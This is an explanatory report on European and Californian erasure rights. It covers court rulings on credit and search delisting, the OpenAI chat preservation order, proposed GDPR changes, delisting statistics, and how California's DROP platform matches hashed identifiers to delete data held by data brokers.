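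The court ruled that a private agency may not keep such information for longer than the public register does. German law lets people make a fresh start after insolvency, and a record of it always counts against them when a lender assesses their credit. Keeping the data after six months was therefore unlawful, and SCHUFA had to erase it. The court let the German judges decide whether SCHUFA could keep its own copy during those six months. Even if it could, the two people could object, and SCHUFA would have to show compelling grounds for keeping the data.

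This comes close to the expiry date that Mayer-Schönberger proposed. It also limits inference directly, because a credit score is a prediction of whether someone will pay. But the court could rely on a deadline that German law had already set for the official source, and no comparable deadline exists for a film comment or a "like".

The EDPB's February 2026 report listed five other erasure cases as pending, including a dispute about a baptism register in Ghent and another about data that an employer had added to a worker's file. The court had already decided one of the five, concerning the German bank Quirin Privatbank, in September 2025. It held that the GDPR does not itself entitle a person who has not asked for erasure to a court order against future unlawful use of their data, although national law may. Hanna can therefore use Article 17 to have a company erase her data, but she may need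 Dutch law to get a court order against future misuse.

### What the 2025 survey found

In 2025, 32 authorities across Europe examined how controllers handle erasure requests. Nine conducted formal investigations and 23 only gathered facts. Together they contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 replies. Most of the controllers that replied had received no erasure requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Controllers tended to refuse either very few requests or more than half of them. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average", and a few rated it "high".

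The EDPB offers two explanations for the high refusal rates. The authorities that conducted formal investigations found that most refusals were justified, so organisations that often refuse may have many records that an exception covers. But the Board also warns that extremely high rates may be a sign of unreliable or inconsistent decisions. Each formal investigation covered only three to nine organisations, too few to settle the question for the whole sample. Small numbers may also explain part of the pattern, since a town hall that receives one request in a year can only have a refusal rate of 0% or 100%.

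Public bodies sent 431 of the replies, or 56%. They often keep records because the law requires it, so they have more reason to refuse erasure than a shop or an app maker does. They may also be less well organised. Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a law firm's summary, reports that 85% of private-sector organisations regularly review their erasure procedures, compared with 25% in the public sector. An average over both groups is therefore a poor guide to what Hanna can expect from a social network.

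Many controllers could also choose whether to answer. Four of the authorities that contacted the most controllers had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, while the other authorities that gathered facts reached at least 60%. The EDPB suggests that some controllers stayed silent because they had no procedure for erasure or feared an investigation. If so, compliance is probably lower than the replies indicate. The authorities also chose different targets. Denmark's looked at online casinos, while Estonia's and Greece's looked at shops with loyalty schemes. Each then judged its own group, so "average" summarizes their impressions and isn't a measurement.

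Reed Smith called the word "average" diplomatic language for widespread inconsistency. The survey shows that many kinds of mistake occur and that the same ones turned up in several countries, but it can't show how common they are. It also provides little evidence about the companies that matter most for inference, because advertising firms and credit scoring agencies were among the least represented sectors.

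The low number of requests may be the most useful result for judging the right to erasure. Customers used it fairly often, but employees, job applicants and people dealing with public services rarely did, even though employers and public bodies hold a lot of data about them. Because the right depends on individual requests, most old records will stay in place if most people never make one.

### The chats that OpenAI had to keep

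Deletion can also fail because of a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the person. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence, such as ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

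OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep them in separate storage, together with "temporary" chats that were supposed to disappear automatically. The order covered users of ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and many businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data at all. As issued, it made no exception for users in Europe.

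If Hanna had deleted her chat about unpaid leave in June 2025, it would have disappeared from her history, but OpenAI would have kept it. The company said only a small team of legal and security staff could open the stored chats. Still, the order created an unusually sensitive collection, because it included many chats that people had tried to delete.

The order's general requirement that OpenAI preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The company went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it still had to keep the material it had already set aside and preserve new data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

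The publishers also wanted users' chats, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of these had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The sample covered conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so it did not include chats written while the preservation order was in force. The publishers' lawyers and experts had to keep the material confidential.

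The experiment by Zaman and Garimella suggests that removing names gives limited protection to this kind of text. A single conversation reveals less than a full history, and the confidentiality rules reduce the risk further, but the users had no say in whether their chats were in the sample.

Under Article 17, a legal duty justifies keeping data only if the duty comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so the American order would not qualify by itself. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims, since it was defending itself in court. But that exception covers only data the company needs for the claim, which probably did not include every deleted chat of every European user. In practice, a company under a New York court order will probably obey it before arguing about European law.

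### How the Digital Omnibus would change erasure

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, by the count in noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Negotiations on a final text can start only after Parliament settles its position, so Article 17 still applies in its present form.

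The Commission proposed applying the GDPR, including its duty to erase data, only to organisations that can actually re-identify the person, as Il Sole 24 Ore explains. The Council rejected this change to the definition of personal data but brought part of the idea back in a new article on pseudonymisation. Under that article, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that can't identify the person behind them, but they would count again if that party passed them to someone who can (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

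Suppose the supermarket sends an analytics firm the purchases of "customer 48213" and keeps the key linking that number to Hanna. If the firm can't identify her, it would have no duty to erase her purchases. The Court of Justice already moved in this direction in a September 2025 judgment, so the article would partly confirm existing case law. It would still narrow erasure in practice if more companies relied on it. The firm might be unable to identify Hanna in 2027 but able to with a better model in 2032. Her rights would then apply, but the firm could have held her purchases for five years by then, and she might not know the firm exists.

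The rules for training AI have caused more argument. Under the Council's text, companies could use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Cornelißen notes that many developers already rely on this basis, although its legality is disputed. If a company relied on it, Hanna would have no consent to withdraw and would have to seek erasure by objecting to the use of the data.

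According to a Council of the EU note, the Commission's proposal included an unconditional right to object to the use of one's data for AI, which would have widened erasure. The Council's October text refers instead to the ordinary right to object, which lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this reference adds nothing because the right would apply anyway. That is correct for data used on the basis of legitimate interest, but the right does not currently cover data held under a contract. Cornelißen reads the text as extending the right to AI processing on any legal basis. On that reading, Hanna could object even where a chatbot company relied on its contract with her.

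The two also disagree about how much protection would remain. According to noyb, using personal data for AI, including chats and posts from decades ago, would become lawful almost automatically. Cornelißen points out that a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. The wording does seem to keep this requirement, since the new article refers to the existing rule that imposes it. But if authorities and courts generally treated AI development as a strong interest, most objections would fail, and old records would be the easiest to reuse because companies already have them.

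Another part of the Council's text would require a company that finds sensitive data, such as health information, in its training material to delete it without waiting for a request. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to stop the data from appearing in the system's answers or reaching other companies. The requirement might help people who don't know that a company has their data, but the alternative is weaker than erasure because the company would still have the data.

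The changes to access requests could matter just as much to Hanna. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the Commission's proposal for letting controllers refuse, delay or charge for such requests if they claim that a person is abusing the right. The Council would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. Some people do make requests only to put pressure on a company, for example during a lawsuit, but people often have to make a request before they can find out whether they have a reason to complain. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and that the proposal is likely to weaken employees' data rights, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute. If the supermarket could refuse Hanna's access request as excessive, she might never learn that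 it had labelled her "likely to change jobs", and would not know to ask it to erase the label.

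## Removing links from search results

If a newspaper has written about Hanna, the exception for freedom of expression will often keep her from having the article erased. She may still be able to make it harder to find, because Europeans can ask a search engine to delist a page so that it no longer appears in searches for their name. This right comes from a dispute about two newspaper pages from 1998.

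### The Google Spain case

In January and March 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices that named Mario Costeja González in connection with a property auction to recover social security debts. In 2010, a Google search for his name still led to both pages in the newspaper's online archive, although the matter had been over for years. He asked Spain's data protection authority to order the newspaper to remove or change the pages, and Google to stop showing them in searches for his name.

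The authority rejected his complaint against *La Vanguardia* because the newspaper had a legal reason to publish the notices. The labour ministry had ordered their publication to attract as many bidders as possible. But the authority upheld his complaint against Google. Google went to court, and the Spanish judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

In May 2014, the CJEU held in *Google Spain SL. v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* that Google is a controller, because it decides why and how its search engine uses personal data. Google had argued that it was not, because it had no control over the pages and did not separate personal data from other information. The court also found that a search result can invade someone's privacy more than the original page does, because anyone who searches for a name gets facts that were scattered across the internet and can turn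 them into "a more or less detailed profile" of the person. This concern is close to the one about inference, since the harm comes from combining records.

Google may have to delist a page that is lawful and accurate, because information can become irrelevant or excessive over time. The person named on the page doesn't have to prove harm. Their rights generally outweigh both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page through their name, unless there is a particular reason to decide otherwise, such as their role in public life. The notices were 16 years old, and the court saw no such reason, though it left the final check to the Spanish judges.

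The newspaper pages could stay online. The CJEU noted that a publisher can sometimes rely on an exemption for journalism that does not seem to cover a search engine. It also held that people do not have to approach the publisher first, because others can easily copy a page and some publishers are not subject to EU law.

### What a delisting changes

Suppose a local newspaper quoted Hanna by name in a 2014 article about patients waiting to see a neurologist in Utrecht. If Google delists the article, it keeps the page in its index but leaves it out of the results for searches of her name.

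| Search | Does the article appear? |
|---|---|
| Hanna's full name, from Utrecht or Berlin | No |
| Her full name and the article's title, from Utrecht | No |
| "Utrecht neurologist waiting list", from Utrecht | Yes |
| Her full name, from New York | Yes |
| Her full name, on the newspaper's own website | Yes |
| Her full name, on another search engine | Yes, unless that company also delists it |

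The article still appears in New York because of a dispute between Google and the CNIL, France's data protection authority. In 2015, the CNIL ordered Google to apply delistings to every version of its search engine. Google removed the links only from its versions for EU countries, and later offered to block them for anyone searching from the requester's country. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016, according to the CJEU's judgment in *Google v CNIL*.

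In September 2019, the court decided that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. A search engine must delist a page in all member states and discourage users there from reaching it through the engine's non-EU versions, according to the CJEU's press release (2019). National authorities may still order worldwide delisting where appropriate (IPPT's case summary, *Google v CNIL*, 2019). France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020. An employer in Utrecht who uses a VPN to appear to be in New York may therefore still find the article about Hanna.

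### How a search engine decides

Hanna must give Google the exact address of each page, so she has to find the pages herself. She must also state the name for which she wants them delisted. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* says this can be a nickname, but she would then have to explain how it relates to her. For her film comments, that explanation carries the same risk as an access request, because it would link them to her name.

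Google's reviewers first consider the person's role in public life. They are less likely to delist criticism of an architect's work than a page about the architect's private life, and they rarely delist anything about a head of government. They also consider whether the information is out of date, how sensitive it is, and whether people searching for the name have a good reason to see it. A future client, for example, might have a good reason to see reviews of a professional. Google defers strongly to a government's decision to keep a record online, and gives weight to journalists' judgment, especially about recent news.

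The EDPB's factsheet *Search engine delisting* (June 2026) gives two examples. A search engine should delist a company directory that still lists someone who left ten years ago, but it may keep an article about a recent corruption scandal involving a senior official. If someone objects, the search engine has to justify keeping the link, as any other data controller would.

In *GC and Others*, decided on the same day as *Google v CNIL*, the CJEU explained how the stricter rules for sensitive information such as health data affect search engines. Google had refused to delist pages about four people, and the CNIL had agreed with Google each time, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest ‘Right To Be Forgotten’ Cases*. One page reported a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children, and another showed a satirical montage of a local politician.

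The court held that the ban on using sensitive data also binds search engines, but only once someone asks for a delisting, so Google doesn't have to check the whole web in advance. After a request, Google may keep a link to sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" for the public's freedom of information (ruling quoted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-136/17/ Judgment*). If a report of criminal proceedings has become outdated, for example after an acquittal, Google has to rearrange the results so that the current legal position comes first, even if it may keep the link.

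These rules would help Hanna with the article about the neurologist, because readers can learn about waiting lists without searching for her name. They would help her less with pages that reveal something only when combined. Google's reviewers assess the pages she lists, and a photograph from a charity run or a thank-you note on a clinic's website may look harmless to them.

In *TU and RE*, decided in December 2022, the CJEU ruled on requests to delist pages alleged to be false. Two people in the investment business wanted Google to delist articles criticising their companies and remove small preview photographs showing them with luxury vehicles. The court held that a person requesting removal must provide evidence that a significant part of the content is clearly wrong, but does not need to win a case against the publisher first. Google does not have to investigate the facts itself, and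 it may refuse if the evidence isn't clear enough. The court also required Google to assess preview photographs separately from the article they come from.

### Six million links

By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests to delist 6,809,234 links, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had delisted 3,028,798 links, or 51.3% of those it had finished reviewing. Manatt's *Remember the Right to Be Forgotten* gives a rate of about 43% for early 2018, so Google must have delisted more than half of the links it has reviewed since then.

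People are also using the right more often. Google's weekly totals show about 177,000 new requests in 2024, up from about 119,000 in 2019. Polskie Radio reported that requests in Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025.

Private individuals have made about 91% of delisting requests since 2016, and politicians and officials less than 2%. Mrkoll, a Swedish website for looking people up, has the most delisted links (57,541), followed by Facebook and a French telephone directory. Delisting such pages makes it harder to find someone's address through Google, but anyone who knows about Mrkoll can still search for the person there.

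### Finding the people behind the requests

Delisting a page can reveal what someone wanted to hide. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with 283 delisted news articles. Google told websites which of their pages it had delisted, but not who had asked. The BBC, the *Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Guardian* then published lists of these pages, many of which concerned sexual offences, murder or financial misconduct.

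The articles named about two people each on average, so each had few possible requesters. The researchers searched the British version of Google for every name together with the article's title. If the article was missing from the results, they concluded that the person named had asked for the delisting. They identified 80 requesters this way, for 103 of the articles. As a check, they repeated these searches on google.com, which did not yet apply delistings, and found the missing article every time. The other 180 articles probably didn't name the requester.

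Xue and colleagues then looked for delisted articles that did not appear on any published list. They collected 85,123 pages from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* and selected 4,164 that seemed likely to have been delisted, for example because they mentioned fraud. In 6,410 searches, they found two delisted articles and the names of the people who had probably requested the delistings. They estimated that someone with enough resources could recover 30% to 40% of all delisted news articles in the EU. They extrapolated this mostly from the British articles, where they had identified requesters for 36%, and two Spanish articles are too few to test the estimate.

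The method works because Google hides a page from some searches but not others. Google could hide the page from every search, but Xue and colleagues expected many people to regard that as censorship. Someone who knew of the article could also still notice that it was missing. In 2016, an attacker also had to get around Google's limits on automated searches. The method could still work today wherever a page appears in a search for its title but disappears when the searcher adds a person's name. The attacker then learns about the article and that the person wanted to hide it.

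The researchers checked whether the published lists had drawn more attention to the people who made the requests. Of the 22 people for whom they had Google search data, 10 became more prominent afterwards and 12 became less prominent, which suggests no general effect. But Costeja González's court victory put his name on thousands of websites.

Xue and colleagues recommended that Google stop telling websites about delistings. The EDPB now advises search engines that they generally do not need to contact the source website.

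### Who should decide what the public can find

Many critics object to letting a private company decide which lawful, accurate pages people can find. Google makes the first decision, and nobody represents the readers. If Google refuses Hanna's request, she can complain to an authority, but a reader who can't find an article won't know there is anything to complain about. Not telling the publisher protects people from the method used by Xue and colleagues, but it makes this problem worse by excluding the party most likely to challenge a bad decision.

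Critics also fear a gradual loss of history. A failed business may seem irrelevant when its owner asks for a delisting, but it may matter again if the owner runs for office ten years later.

Defenders of the right reply that search engines have to weigh the public's interest and that the source remains available. Google's published examples give some support to the first point. Google refused to delist documents from the 1980s about a person's involvement in important events in South America, and articles about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice. It did delist a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions. On the second point, a historian studying debt auctions of the 1990s could still find the notices in *La Vanguardia* without knowing anyone's name.

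This reply is less convincing for people who have only a name to search, such as a patient checking a surgeon, because they depend on Google having judged the public interest correctly. The source itself is also sometimes changed. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a Belgian order requiring the newspaper *Le Soir* to remove a driver's name from an online article about a fatal crash in 1994.

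Delisting has probably hidden little news overall. Xue and colleagues estimated that, in 2016, news sites accounted for only about 75,000 of the 1.5 million links people had asked Google to delist, and they considered Google's decisions fair. But Google chose the examples it published, and outsiders can't check the rest, so nobody knows how often it hides something the public needs.

### The United States and Canada

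A similar right is unlikely in the United States because the First Amendment strongly protects publishing truthful information that was lawfully obtained. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned an award of damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. If the First Amendment protected the newspaper even in that case, a law against linking to an old auction notice would have little chance of being upheld.

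American courts have treated search results as a form of speech. In 2014, a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit against the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving out pro-democracy material, reasoning that choosing and ranking results resembles a newspaper editor's work. A law that forced Google to remove lawful results would interfere with the same kind of choice. Google can still remove results voluntarily, and Americans can ask it to remove those that show their home address or phone number.

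Canada may come closer to the European position. Its privacy commissioner found that Google had broken federal privacy law and should delist articles about a person from searches for their name, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canadians can de-list some information from search engine results*. Google refused, citing freedom of expression and access to information.

### AI summaries and chatbots

Search engines increasingly answer questions directly. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary links, summarise several pages, and chatbots with web search produce similar summaries. If such an answer mentions Hanna's visit to a neurologist, removing the link to the article does little to hide the visit.

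The 2014 judgment required Google to remove links from a list of results. Read literally, it does not cover a sentence in an AI summary. But the court was worried that a name search would help people put together a profile, and an AI summary helps them do that even more. A court could therefore reasonably extend the right to AI answers about a named person. No court appears to have decided the question by December 2026, and neither the EDPB's factsheet nor Google's guide mentions AI answers.

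The closest ruling so far concerned false statements. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted two publishers an injunction over an AI Overview (Becker and Hill, 2026, *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*). The summary had associated the publishers with subscription traps and fraud. According to the German broadcaster DW, Google argued that it had not adopted other websites' content as its own, but the court treated the summary as Google's own content. Google says it will appeal, according to the Australian university UTS (2026).

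If other courts agree, Hanna could ask Google to erase the statement itself, without relying on the rules for links. Google might then claim the same freedom of expression as a publisher. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court has raised the question of whether AI Overviews count as part of an online search engine, in a competition case brought by surgeons. An answer under competition law would not settle the matter for data protection, but the question shows how uncertain the legal status of these summaries is.

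Whether a delisted article appears in an AI answer also depends on how the company builds its answers. If Google used only pages that it would show in a search for Hanna's name, the article would stay out of the summary. Search Engine Roundtable describes a test in which a site that Google had removed from its index also disappeared from its AI answers, without the delay of several days seen earlier. But a delisted article remains in the index. An AI system that runs its own searches might look for "Utrecht neurologist waiting list", find the article and include Hanna's name in its answer. A chatbot may also use a different search engine, which would need a separate delisting request, or repeat something from its training data, which delisting does not affect.

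### Searching from a fact to a name

Delisting helps Hanna against a landlord or new colleague who searches Google for her name and looks at the first page of results. It protects her much less from someone who starts with anonymous comments and tries to find out who wrote them, as the AI agent tested by Lermen and colleagues did. Someone who noticed from Hanna's film comments that she lived in Utrecht and had trouble with her hand could search for neurology patients there. That search would still return the 2014 article, which names her.

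Companies that collect web pages in bulk don't need to search for anyone's name either, because they can copy the pages directly from the websites. If a data broker copied the article in 2015, it can still add "possible nerve condition" to Hanna's profile in 2035, and she would have to ask the broker itself to delete its copy.

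## Deleting records from hundreds of data brokers at once

Hanna can ask a data broker to delete its copy of the article only if she knows the broker exists. Brokers get their data from other companies and public sources, so the people in their files have rarely heard of them. California keeps a public registry of more than 600 brokers, and in 2026 it began letting residents send one deletion request to all of them. Until then, residents had to contact each broker separately, and researchers and journalists who tried this often got no useful answer.

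### Asking one broker at a time

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020, lets residents ask a business to give them a copy of their data, stop selling it, or delete it. Few people use these rights against brokers. Of about 570 registered brokers, 145 reported no deletion requests for 2024 and another 130 reported fewer than 100, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). One location-data company, Cuebiq, reported 26 million, but its total included people's advertising choices and requests that its partners had passed on.

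Some brokers made their deletion pages hard to find. The Markup's *We caught companies making it harder to delete your personal data online* (2025) examined the websites of all 499 brokers then registered and found that 35 used code that kept pages with deletion or opt-out instructions out of search results. Five of the pages listed in the registry did not exist. Telesign put the link to its form about 7,000 words into its privacy policy. Most of the companies that replied said they hadn't known about the code, and more than ten removed it.

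Tedious forms were a far more common obstacle than hidden pages. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined the request process at 250 brokers and estimated that 88% of all registered brokers offered a way to request deletion. But 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder, such as a separate form for each right, asking for the same details again. One broker made the researchers solve eight CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated visitors) in a row.

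Two studies from the University of California, Irvine, tested how brokers respond to requests. In the first, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher requested a copy of their own data from 454 brokers. No answer came from 195 of them (43%). Most of the others said they had nothing, and only 22 supplied any data. To check the researcher's identity, 45 brokers asked for sensitive details such as a social security number, an identity card or a selfie. Six received a full social security number, and only two of those answered the request. Someone in Hanna's position would therefore have to give new information to a company she doesn't know to find out whether it already has data about her.

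For the second study in *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues sent deletion requests to 322 brokers in late 2025 on behalf of an invented man. Only 97 told him the result. Others may have counted the page confirming receipt of his form as their answer, so probably fewer ignored him than these numbers suggest. Sending the requests took a computer science student about 25 hours.

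The man did not exist, so the study could not test whether brokers really delete data. But 2.5% of the brokers reported an outcome that could not be true, usually that they had deleted his data. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people whose names the researchers used, and one attached a sample of its records that included real people.

A request for a copy can also end in an unwanted deletion. Ars Technica's *I asked 100 companies for my data. Some deleted it instead* (2026) describes a reporter's email asking Crunchbase, which runs a database of start-ups, for a copy and stating that this was not a deletion request. Two days later, Crunchbase replied that it had permanently deleted the reporter's account, though it kept its other data. It blamed a processing error. BeenVerified, a people-search company, answered a similar request by removing the reporter's phone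 number and email address from its search results, and then said it couldn't verify who the reporter was.

Paid services will send deletion requests for a customer, but van Kempen and colleagues cite a 2025 test of ten such services in which none was fully effective. The customer also has to trust one more company with their details.

### One request to every registered broker

The CCPA's general right to delete covers only data that a business collected from the consumer, as Gueorguieva and colleagues point out, and brokers mostly get their data from other sources. A broker that wanted to refuse a deletion request therefore had a good argument. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) calls the right "practically inapplicable" to brokers. The group co-sponsored the law that replaced it for deleting data from brokers, and its description is a little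 strong, because brokers that publish figures say they grant more than 80% of deletion requests.

That newer law, the Delete Act of 2023, covers a consumer's personal information from any source, including inferences, unless an exemption applies. It required the state to build a website where residents can make a single request. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, opened this Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

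Hanna can't use DROP because she lives in the Netherlands. If she had lived in Sacramento for several years instead, she would first use another state agency's system to prove that she was a California resident. DROP stores only whether she passed, so she would then have to enter some of the same details again. CalPrivacy's *How DROP works* lists a name, date of birth and ZIP code as the minimum. She could add other names, email addresses, phone numbers and old ZIP codes, as well as the identification numbers of her car, television and phone's advertising profile.

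DROP immediately hashes these details, turning each into a code with a fixed calculation. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. Nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the text.

CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* sets out what brokers must do next. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the codes for the kinds of identifier it holds, so a broker that has only email addresses downloads only the email list. It puts its own records into a standard format, for instance by changing capital letters to lower case, and hashes them with the same calculation. If one of its codes matches one of Hanna's, it must delete all the non-exempt information it has linked to her and tell its service providers and contractors to do the same. It must finish and report back within 45 days of the download, so Hanna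 may wait 90 days for an answer.

### When the codes do not match

Hanna's request contains her current email address and a combination of her name ("Hanna Visser"), birth date and current ZIP code. DROP treats that combination as one piece of text with one code. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| What the broker has on file | Code of Hanna's entry | Code of the broker's entry | Match? |
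|---|---|---|---|
| Her current email address in capital letters | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| The email address she used until 2022 | 7c1e | b09a | No |
| "Hannah Visser", with the right birth date and ZIP code | 52fd | e6a3 | No |
| "Hanna Visser", with the right birth date and an old ZIP code | 52fd | 18d4 | No |

The standard format removes the difference in capital letters, but it doesn't correct spelling mistakes or link an old address to a current one. A person would see that "Hannah Visser" with the same birthday is probably Hanna, but hashing hides the similarity, because the code for "Hannah" is no closer to the code for "Hanna" than any other code is. A broker that knows her only by her old email address will answer "not found", even if it has ten years of records of her movements.

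If Hanna adds the old address to her request, its code will match and the broker must delete everything it has linked to that address. But she has to remember identifiers she stopped using long ago, so DROP is least reliable for old records, which are the ones that matter for long-term inference. The problem is probably smaller with large brokers, because they specialise in connecting people's old and new details, and one current phone number in the file would be enough for a match.

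Besides "pending", Hanna may see four answers next to a broker's name:

- **Deleted:** The broker found her and deleted whatever the law required. It may have kept exempt information.
- **Exempted:** The broker has information about her, but the law allows it to keep all of it.
- **Opted out:** The broker may keep her information but can no longer sell or share it.
- **Not found:** The broker has nothing about her, or has something and couldn't match it.

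"Opted out" usually means that several people share an identifier, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). If Hanna enters a home phone number that her husband also uses, the broker can't tell which records are hers. It must stop selling information about both of them, although he never asked. This keeps her data from new buyers, but the broker can still analyse it.

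In *The Fine Print*, a privacy company's blog guide to brokers' replies, Tobin (2026) notes that "deleted" does not show which fields a broker kept. Tobin suggests that brokers give a category of reason, such as "public record". This would help Hanna judge what someone could still infer, and it would not expose the information itself.

### Keeping an identifier so that the deletion lasts

Suppose a broker deletes everything about Hanna in September, then buys a new file of customer data in November that includes her details. If the broker kept no record of her, it can't know that she asked for deletion. Something similar happened to the Belgian telephone customer whose details returned to Proximus's directories after a routine update.

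Brokers therefore have to keep a suppression list of identifiers for people who have asked for deletion. Before selling newly collected records, a broker compares them with the list and removes the records of anyone listed. It must do this even for people it could not find at first. If a broker reports "not found" in September and receives Hanna's data in November, it has to delete the data and change its answer to "deleted", without Hanna sending another request.

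Lasting deletion thus requires hundreds of companies, including companies that never had any data about her, to keep something that identifies her. CalPrivacy tells brokers to keep only the minimum they need and to use it for nothing else. Hashing also limits the risk, but less than it may seem. A broker has to be able to calculate the codes itself, so it can check any email address or phone number it already knows against them. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, few enough for a computer to try them all.

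The list reveals little beyond the fact that someone asked for deletion. Its email addresses are also far less useful for inference than the location history or purchases the broker had to delete. For most people this is a good trade, as long as brokers obey the rule against using the list for anything else.

### The first results

CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports that more than 300,000 people had signed up by 2 June 2026, when the registry contained 581 brokers. By the start of October, more than 550,000 people had signed up and the registry contained over 650 brokers. Those users were about 1.6% of Californians who use the internet, based on an estimate of about 35 million cited in PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*.

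Many people probably don't know that DROP exists. White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that only 20% of consumers in a CalPrivacy survey had heard of the agency. Even so, 550,000 people is a large number compared with the old system, under which a quarter of brokers received no deletion requests in a year.

CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), published on 6 October, gives the first results. It reports that 99% of users had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. The page describes these as figures for the first three months, but brokers had been processing requests for only a little over two. Brokers have up to 90 days to report, so the numbers may still rise.

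These figures suggest that brokers have data about far more people than they admitted when asked one at a time. The Irvine researcher who wrote to 454 brokers received data from 22. This one person, who had lived in California only since 2021, may not be typical, but such a large gap probably also reflects brokers that never replied or failed to find a record they had.

The results are weaker evidence that the data are gone, because brokers report their own deletions, and the Irvine study with the invented man showed that some report deletions that never happened. CalPrivacy also did not publish how often brokers answered "not found" or "opted out", figures that would show how well the matching works. A hundred brokers are only about 15% of those registered, and nobody outside the brokers knows how many of the rest have a file under an old address.

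Independent audits of brokers start only in 2028. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked for volunteers in June to help test whether brokers comply, but no independent test of DROP appears to have been published by early December. A good test would enlist real people and request a copy of their data from each broker after it reports a deletion. Van Kempen and colleagues propose this method for future work, but the results could be hard to interpret if a broker answers access requests badly.

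### Records that a DROP request does not reach

A DROP request does not cover information that a company collected directly from its own customer. If Hanna used a loyalty card at a supermarket in Sacramento, the supermarket could keep its record of her purchases until she asked it to delete them under the CCPA's general right to deletion. She would have to send that kind of request to each company separately, whereas a single DROP request reaches hundreds of data brokers.

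The deletion rules cover only part of some companies' data. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) explains that a business can be a data broker for information it got outside its direct relationship with a customer. A shop that buys information about its customers and resells it might have to delete what it bought about Hanna but not its records of her orders. Her weather app could also keep selling her location to brokers after they had deleted their copies. The brokers would have to delete it each time, so she should also tell the app to stop selling it.

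Public information is a larger gap. California's definition of personal information excludes public government records, such as home ownership records, and much of what people have made public themselves. A broker might therefore be able to keep Hanna's film comments, and could probably keep its copy of the newspaper article about the neurologist. The AI agent tested by Lermen and colleagues identified people from text like Hanna's comments. European law has no such general exception, so Hanna has a stronger claim against a broker in Utrecht than she would have in Sacramento.

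Other laws exempt some records, including certain credit reports and medical data. According to Tobin, a broker may use records it keeps under an exemption only for the exempt purpose, not for marketing. This limits what the broker may infer from them.

Brokers that never register will not download Hanna's request. White (2026) reports in *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement* that the registry grew from 459 brokers in June 2025 to more than 575 in February 2026. CalPrivacy was pursuing unregistered brokers at the time, so some of the growth probably came from companies that should have registered earlier. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite research that found hundreds of brokers registered in one of four states but not in the others. Some of these brokers may have no data about Californians, but others probably do.

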